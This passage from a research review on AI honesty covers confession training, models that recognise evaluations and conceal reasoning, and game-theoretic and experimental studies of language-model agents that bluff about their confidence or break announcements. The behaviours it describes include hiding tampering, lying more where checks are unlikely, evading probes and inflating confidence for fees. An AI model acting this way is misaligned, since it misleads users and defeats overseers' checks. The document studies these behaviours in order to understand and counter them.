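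This makes the truth the easiest report to learn when the misconduct is blatant, but not necessarily when it is subtle, as some readers of Barak and colleagues' post pointed out. In one reader's example, a model has tampered with a measurement. If it says nothing, the judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing. If it confesses, the judge has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking it as wrong. Silence is then the better choice unless the penalty for concealment is at least 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession. A model that stays silent about the tampering might still confess to a minor fault to make its report look complete.

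In reply to such objections, Barak and colleagues say they are exploring judges with more computing time and a heavy penalty for failing to report tampering. Both would help with misconduct that a judge can sometimes find. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

### Whether a system can recognise a check

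If a system can recognise some checks, it can lie more safely in its other reports. Suppose a grader checks 10 reports in 100, and the system recognises 8 of those checks. Of the other 92 reports, only 2 are checked. For honesty to be the better choice in those 92 cases, L has to be at least 45, five times the original figure.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be under evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests and found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, and in 50.6 per cent when the model reasoned for longest. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo does not regard the low rate as substantial evidence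 about Astra's alignment.

Suspecting a test does not necessarily change what a model does. In the coding simulation, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model said it suspected a test, Astra received about 57 per cent fewer, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. But OpenAI found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may sometimes suspect a test without saying so.

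The judge of a confession does not need to know the true answer in advance, so developers can ask for confessions throughout ordinary training. Barak and colleagues hope this will stop models from learning to confess only in special safety exercises.

However, mixing checks into ordinary work does not help with claims that nobody can check. A developer can audit one in ten claims that a program passed its tests, but she can't audit any claims about hidden motives. The system can tell these apart by the subject of the question alone, without suspecting a test. For claims about motives, q is 0, so no penalty satisfies the audit condition. Honesty about motives has to come from a habit the system learned on other subjects.

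### Habits and calculations

A trained model may never have compared g with L. Training makes a behaviour more likely if it earned more reward than the alternatives in the cases the grader scored, and this can leave a habit that persists after the reward stops. A model might then tell the truth even where a calculating liar would see no risk in lying. Barak and colleagues suggest that honesty in confessions could become a habit of this kind.

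Self-report fine-tuning offers some evidence that training a model to be honest about one thing can make it honest about others. Training GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers to school questions also led it to reveal secret instructions, which it had not been trained to do. OpenAI's newest model, Astra, is also more honest about its work in some respects. When a search tool was unavailable, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra did. However, OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one method.

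A model's habit of admitting failure can also be fragile. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had already learned to admit failure and trained it 20 separate times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. The 20 resulting models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 per cent of their failures. The average admission rate was 63 per cent, close to the 68 per cent before this training, so the training mainly made honesty unpredictable.

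Even the same partly trained model could end up with a high or a low rate of admission. Feng and colleagues saved a model partway through training and continued training from that point ten times, changing only the random choices. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final rates ranged from 11 to 88 per cent.

Other phrases were just as unstable when nothing in the prompt determined their use. Depending on the training run, models said "Thanks for the question" anywhere from never to 90 per cent of the time. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to say it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that honest reporting needs continued reinforcement, at least while the model is learning other things. Feng and colleagues made admissions much more consistent by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour after a failure,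 but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

### Sincerity or agreement with the grader

A system that can't recognise checks and has a stable habit might still have learned the wrong habit. The habits "say what I take to be true" and "say what the grader will accept" produce the same reports except where the grader is wrong or can't judge. The three premises can therefore all be true of an insincere system, because a system that behaves the same way everywhere might be consistently telling graders what they would believe.

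Eliciting latent knowledge is AI researchers' term for getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check its answers. Critics of confessions consider these cases the method's main weakness, arguing that when harm is hard to see, a model may report what a person would conclude from the obvious signs alone. Consistent grading errors are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to match them.

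OpenAI's weak-judge experiment does not settle whether the model was reporting sincerely or only optimizing for the judge's approval. The model confessed to faults that the judge would have missed on its own, but the judge could easily confirm a fault once the model had pointed it out. The model would therefore have confessed in either case.

Li and colleagues chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so that its apparent belief differed from the answer key. They trained one version to call its answers true or false according to the key, and another to do so according to its own belief. The version trained on the key mostly lost the ability to transfer honesty to hidden objectives, while the version trained on its own belief kept much of it. This suggests that the successful training taught GPT-4.1 to report what it believed, and that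 a grader who treats sincere errors as lies may teach something else.

Researchers can also compare a model's reports with what a probe reads from its activations. On some of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training could still read the right answer after the model had learned to give a false one that was rewarded. The model still had the information that its answer was false. This comparison is useful only while the probe isn't used to compute the reward, because rewarding a model for satisfying a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector.

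In a stronger test, researchers would plant facts that the model can see but its training grader could not have discovered. They could then tell the model that the grader has a particular blind spot and see whether its reports change. A sincere model would report the same thing either way, while one that had learned to satisfy the grader would have a reason to hide whatever falls in the blind spot. The researchers would also need to ask about misconduct that never happened, since a model that confesses to everything would otherwise pass. Because Feng and colleagues' results varied so much, the researchers should repeat the test on several models from the same training procedure.

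## Confidence reports when an AI system gains from being relied on

Training may teach an AI system to state its confidence honestly, but the system may then be used where it gains by sounding confident. A coding agent that charges by the task earns nothing by admitting that a task is too hard for it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask what such an agent will say about its chances of success and how far its reputation restrains it. In their model, the receiver doubts both the agent's motives and its competence, whereas in the earlier models of reputation she doubted only one or the other. She sees how the agent performs only if she gives it work.

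### Payoffs, types and trust

A user has one task in each of two rounds. A finished task is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5 to her, or pay the agent 0.1 to try. These values are from the experiment below. Doing the task herself leaves her with 0.5, so she wants to delegate only if the agent's probability of success is above 0.6.

An agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. An able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20 per cent easy. An agent is also either honest or strategic, independently of its ability. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has.

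In each round, the agent learns whether the task is easy and reports "high" or "low", and then the user decides whether to delegate. If she delegates, she pays the fee regardless of the outcome and sees whether the agent succeeded. If she does the task herself, she doesn't learn how the agent would have done.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it reports "high" confidence on every task if that gets it hired. Suppose half of all agents are honest and half are able. After a "high" report, the task is easy two times in three and the agent succeeds with probability 0.62. That is just enough for the receiver to delegate, which Arghal and colleagues call conditional trust. If only 30 per cent of agents were honest, the probability would be 0.56 and the receiver would refuse to delegate whatever the agent reported, which they call distrust. Under blind trust,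 the receiver delegates even after a "low" report. This requires the receiver to be at least 74 per cent sure that the agent is able, but not too sure that it is honest, because a "low" report from an honest agent means the task is hard.

### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the user expects every agent to tell the truth in the first round. She then takes each "high" to mean that the task is easy, and assumes any failure is one of the 15 per cent of easy tasks that go wrong. She starts with even odds on both honesty and ability, and the table shows how her beliefs change and what she does next.

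| What she expects in round one | What happens | Probability honest | Probability able | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents tell the truth | "Low" | 0.50 | 0.20 | Refuses |
| All agents tell the truth | "High", then success or failure | 0.50 | 0.80 | Delegates on "high" |
| Strategic agents always say "high" | "Low" | 1.00 | 0.20 | Delegates on "high" |
| Strategic agents always say "high" | "High", then success | 0.46 | 0.75 | Delegates on "high" |
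| Strategic agents always say "high" | "High", then failure | 0.13 | 0.36 | Refuses |

If the receiver expects the truth, a strategic agent with a hard task gains by reporting "high" confidence. It collects the fee now, and even if it fails, it looks able enough to be hired again and collect the next one. An honest report would lose it both fees. The agent can therefore lie safely when the receiver trusts it, and Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

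Once the receiver expects bluffing, a failure counts against the agent. A success improves the agent's reputation for ability but slightly hurts its reputation for honesty, because strategic agents say "high" more often than honest ones.

How much this restrains a strategic agent depends on how it weighs the two fees. Let w be its weight on this round's fee and 1 − w its weight on the next. At even odds, bluffing about a hard task earns the fee now, and the next one only if the agent happens to succeed. If the user expects strategic agents to bluff every time, saying "low" proves honesty and secures the next fee. Bluffing is better if

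w + 0.15(1 − w) > 1 − w,

which means w above 0.46.

A more patient agent still bluffs about 65 per cent of the time. If it bluffed less, an admission would be weaker evidence of honesty, and the user would refuse it the next task because it seemed less able. At 65 per cent, an admission leaves her undecided about whether to give it the next task. Further patience changes only how often she does so, not how often the agent bluffs.

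Arghal and colleagues call a reputation fragile if one failure would destroy it, as here, and robust if it would survive. Suppose the user starts out 90 per cent sure of both the agent's honesty and its ability. A failure lowers her confidence in its honesty to 75 per cent, but she still delegates the next time, so the reputation is robust. A strategic agent with this reputation bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. In a narrow range of beliefs, the reputation is exposed, meaning that the user stops trusting the agent after any task she delegates on a "high" report, even if the task succeeds. In that range, the agent bluffs every time only if w is above one half.

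### When under-reporting pays

Reporting "low" confidence on an easy task benefits an agent only if the user treats "low" at least as favourably as "high". Suppose four agents in five are strategic, half of all tasks are easy, and strategic agents report "low" on every easy task and "high" on 70 per cent of hard tasks. The probability that a task is easy is then 0.65 after a "low" report and only 0.26 after a "high" one. The user does better to read the reports in reverse, like the firm that knew Sally's code was reversed.

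Honest agents make under-reporting harder to sustain, because they say "high" about every easy task. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting can occur in equilibrium only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. In such an equilibrium, the strategic agent must also over-report its confidence on some hard tasks. These equilibria exist for some payoffs and beliefs, but they require several further conditions.

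### What the model leaves out

These results do not conflict with the folk theorem, because with only two rounds the user cannot threaten a long period of disbelief. Arghal and colleagues use the second round to represent everything that comes later, but they consider only strategies that depend on the user's current beliefs about the agent. This rules out agreed punishments such as the grim trigger.

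The user is also short-sighted, in that she never delegates an unpromising task just to find out how good the agent is. If she did, the agent would have less opportunity to hide its failures.

The most important assumption is probably that the agent earns its fee whatever the outcome. Suppose instead that it earned 0.1 for a success and paid a charge for a failure. In a single round, any charge above 0.1 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.018, would make hard tasks unprofitable, while easy ones would remain profitable. A user who can see failures and charge for them can therefore deter the agent from taking hard tasks, an option the model excludes.

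### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's position. The prompt described the user as rational and short-sighted, and gave the payoffs, the user's current beliefs and the weight on each round. It also gave the model's true probability of success, so ignorance of its own abilities cannot explain a false report. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down the payoff it expected from each one in this round and the next. The researchers tried 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks for each, and got 3,999 usable answers.

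The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the hard tasks and on 98 per cent of the easy ones. With w at 0.65, the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task whenever the user could trust the agent, and the model bluffed on 72 per cent. Where the theory predicts that the user would refuse whatever the agent reported, it still bluffed on about 47 per cent. (Because the model lied less than the theory predicts, a user who knew its habits would have delegated in some of these cases, so lying there was not always pointless.)

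The model responded to the incentives. It bluffed more when w rose from 0.45 to 0.65, as the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation. But the increase was about as large when its reputation was robust, where the theory predicts constant bluffing. The payoffs it wrote down may explain this. It put the chance of delegation after a "high" report at 68 per cent on average when delegation was certain, and it expected less than half of the next fee even when that fee was safe.

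The bluffing rate ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five wordings of the prompt, and the published headline figure is the lowest. Arghal and colleagues took no rate from a sixth version, which described only the payoffs, because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent had to say the opposite of the truth.

In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence that it was right, once when asked plainly and once as an agent in the game. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

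| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Right answers among those with at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers. Arghal and colleagues could not find out why the game made the model less accurate. The third row is better evidence of distorted reporting because it shows the model's confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

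### How the reports could destroy 68 per cent of the gains

The estimate that these reports destroy 68 per cent of the gains from delegation was calculated from the measured bluffing rates, and no users took part. It compares three cases: no agent, an agent that always reports honestly, and an agent that may report strategically to a user who takes every report at face value.

For example, a user might put even odds on an agent's honesty and on its ability. She gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task rather than doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. Half of all tasks are easy, so honest reports would gain her 0.125 a round on average. If the strategic half of agents bluff on 56 per cent of hard tasks in the first round, she loses 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.063, or half the gain. If they bluff on every hard task in the second round, she loses 0.113, or 90 per cent of the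 gain. The average loss over the two rounds is 70 per cent of the gain, close to the published figure, which covers all the combinations of beliefs.

The experiment measured only the first round. Arghal and colleagues assume that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where 66 per cent of the total loss arises. On these figures, the user loses about 46 per cent of her possible first-round gain because of the measured behaviour alone.

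Arghal and colleagues attribute 71 per cent of the loss to information that the reports no longer contain, which the user cannot recover even if she knows the agent's habits. In the example, the tasks that the agent reports as "high" in the first round still succeed about 70 per cent of the time, so a user who knows about the bluffing would keep delegating all of them, including the hard ones.

The loss also depends on how many agents are strategic and how many are able. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user is better off without one unless at least 64 per cent of them are able. This calculation assumes that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. But in a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less when the researchers told it that it had low ability.

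### Whether an assigned incentive tells us about ordinary use

The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. A model that bluffs under these instructions may be playing the role it was given. Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that a model does not breach its honesty norms by playing a role or lying to a user at that user's request. By that standard, the 56 per cent figure measures how well a model follows an assignment rather than how honest it is.

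The game prompt in the mathematics experiment introduced the fee and the strategic role together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A control that kept the fee and dropped the role would do so.

Other experiments suggest that a payoff alone may have little effect. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play the sender in one round of Crawford and Sobel's game, with biases of up to 0.12. The models behaved almost the same way whether they were told to maximise their payoff or to be honest. They usually reported the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

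As in Kartik's model, a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it from the inflated claims, so the models gained nothing from exaggerating. They also revealed far more than the theory allows. At a bias of 0.12, where only two coarse messages are possible in equilibrium, their reports contained about four and a half times as much information as predicted. The four reasoning models could communicate strategically by being vaguer, but did so only when prompted. When told how many intervals to use, they named a correct one in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, while the other models almost never did.

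A third design does not instruct models to deceive. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes simple games in which 18 models choose an action and write a message about it to the other player. A mismatch between the message and the action counts as deception only if it benefits the model. This design is closer to ordinary use, although the prompt still states the model's payoffs.

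Arghal and colleagues argue that their work is relevant in practice because the incentive can arise without anyone writing it down. They cite evidence that tuning models on human feedback produces manipulation and flattery. If users reward confident answers, training could teach a system to sound confident without any instruction to be strategic. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to vary what the training rewards while keeping the prompt the same.

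### Whether repetition makes language models honest

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language models played six different games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model privately wrote a plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Everyone saw the actions afterwards, so the announcements were much easier to check than a report about a private state.

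Playing repeated rounds reduced broken announcements in some games but not in others. In one game, diners split a bill and each gains by ordering the expensive meal. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement every time in the first round, 6 per cent of the time in the second, and 12 to 28 per cent of the time in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its announcements in every round. In another game, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, its rate rose from 10 per cent to about 35 per cent.

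Breaking an announcement did not always hurt the other players. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98 per cent of its announcements in the dining game by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and its group earned almost the highest shared payoff.

In groups of different models, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues had the models rate one another's trustworthiness after each round, so inattention to reputation is not the obvious explanation for the gaps.

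*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) reports on five agents that played 50 successive games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the group. The agents remembered earlier games and described one another after each game. They called one player, Charlie, "subtle" 38 times, which the paper treats as a stable reputation. But they also called another player, Diana, "subtle" 35 times, so the label did little to distinguish the two players.

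### Who carries the reputation

A reputation restrains a sender if the record follows them, they lose something when it gets worse, and they cannot easily leave it behind. For a human broker, these conditions all concern one person, but for an AI system they may concern a conversation, a model version or a developer.

Reputation is unlikely to keep an AI system's confidence reports truthful within a single conversation, because any trust the system earns disappears at the end unless it stores memories. *Synergy* (2026) similarly argues that when agents deal with one another online without lasting identities, every interaction starts from zero and others have only an agent's claims about itself to go on. An AI system in a single conversation also has nothing to lose later, unless training has made it act as if it did. In the Confidence Game experiment, the prompt described a second round that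 never took place.

A model version has a much longer record because all its copies run on the same weights, so evidence about one copy is evidence about the others. Anthropic's constitution describes Claude as in an "unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all of them. If a model lies in one conversation in a thousand and users notice 1 per cent of the lies, they will discover about ten over a million conversations. These discoveries affect the model's reputation only if users share them, and more conversations do not expose lies that no user could ever detect.

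When one copy of a model lies, the loss of trust falls on other copies and on the developer that sells access to them, not on the copy that lied. The developer most closely resembles the long-run player in reputation theory, since it outlasts each version and earns more when people trust its products. But it chooses how to train the model, not what the model says in each case. Its concern for its reputation can therefore make individual reports more honest only through training, and it is hard to reward honesty that nobody can check. The developer may also profit when users rely on the model too much.

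When a new model replaces an old one, past behaviour becomes a less reliable guide to future behaviour. The new version can inherit its predecessor's reputation but behave differently. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored worse than earlier Claude models on a test of honesty under pressure. A firm can change owners without its customers knowing, but a new model is usually announced, so users at least know when to start checking again.

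The answer is less clear for agents that keep their own memory while the model underneath them changes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) asks whether an agent is still the same after someone moves its memory elsewhere, and which of two copies is the original. It notes that the answers affect accountability, commitment and trust. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent consists of its stored identity, memory and code, and can survive a change of model. This definition works for deciding who is responsible for an unfinished task, but it is less useful for predicting honesty because, as the paper acknowledges, the model still shapes how the agent behaves. A user who trusts an agent because of its record should therefore want to know which model produced that record.

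Researchers can partly measure whether an identity survives such a change. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether agents keep to an assigned identity during ordinary work, and finds that they omit some parts of it when running on different models.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it business. At any time the agent can cheat by taking part of the value that customers have entrusted to it, then start again with a worse reputation or a new name. A good reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also lets the agent steal more because customers entrust more to it. Whether the agent stays honest depends on how much cheating would bring in, how much a fresh start costs and how long it would need to rebuild its business. The model treats the length of a record separately from its score, since a perfect rating from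 three customers attracts less work than one from three thousand.

In the accept-or-refuse game at δ = 0.9, with every lie exposed, receivers had to disbelieve a sender for four rounds after a lie to deter him from lying. A sender who can win trust under a new name within three rounds will therefore lie. If receivers trust new names at once, he will stay honest only if he also forfeits a deposit of at least 1, his whole gain from the lie, when he lies.

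Gatta and colleagues consider such deposits as a remedy for markets where software agents trade under names that anyone can create. A larger deposit makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes honest work more expensive, so the agent may put less effort into its service. Their model does not address owners who run many agents at once and have them give one another good ratings.
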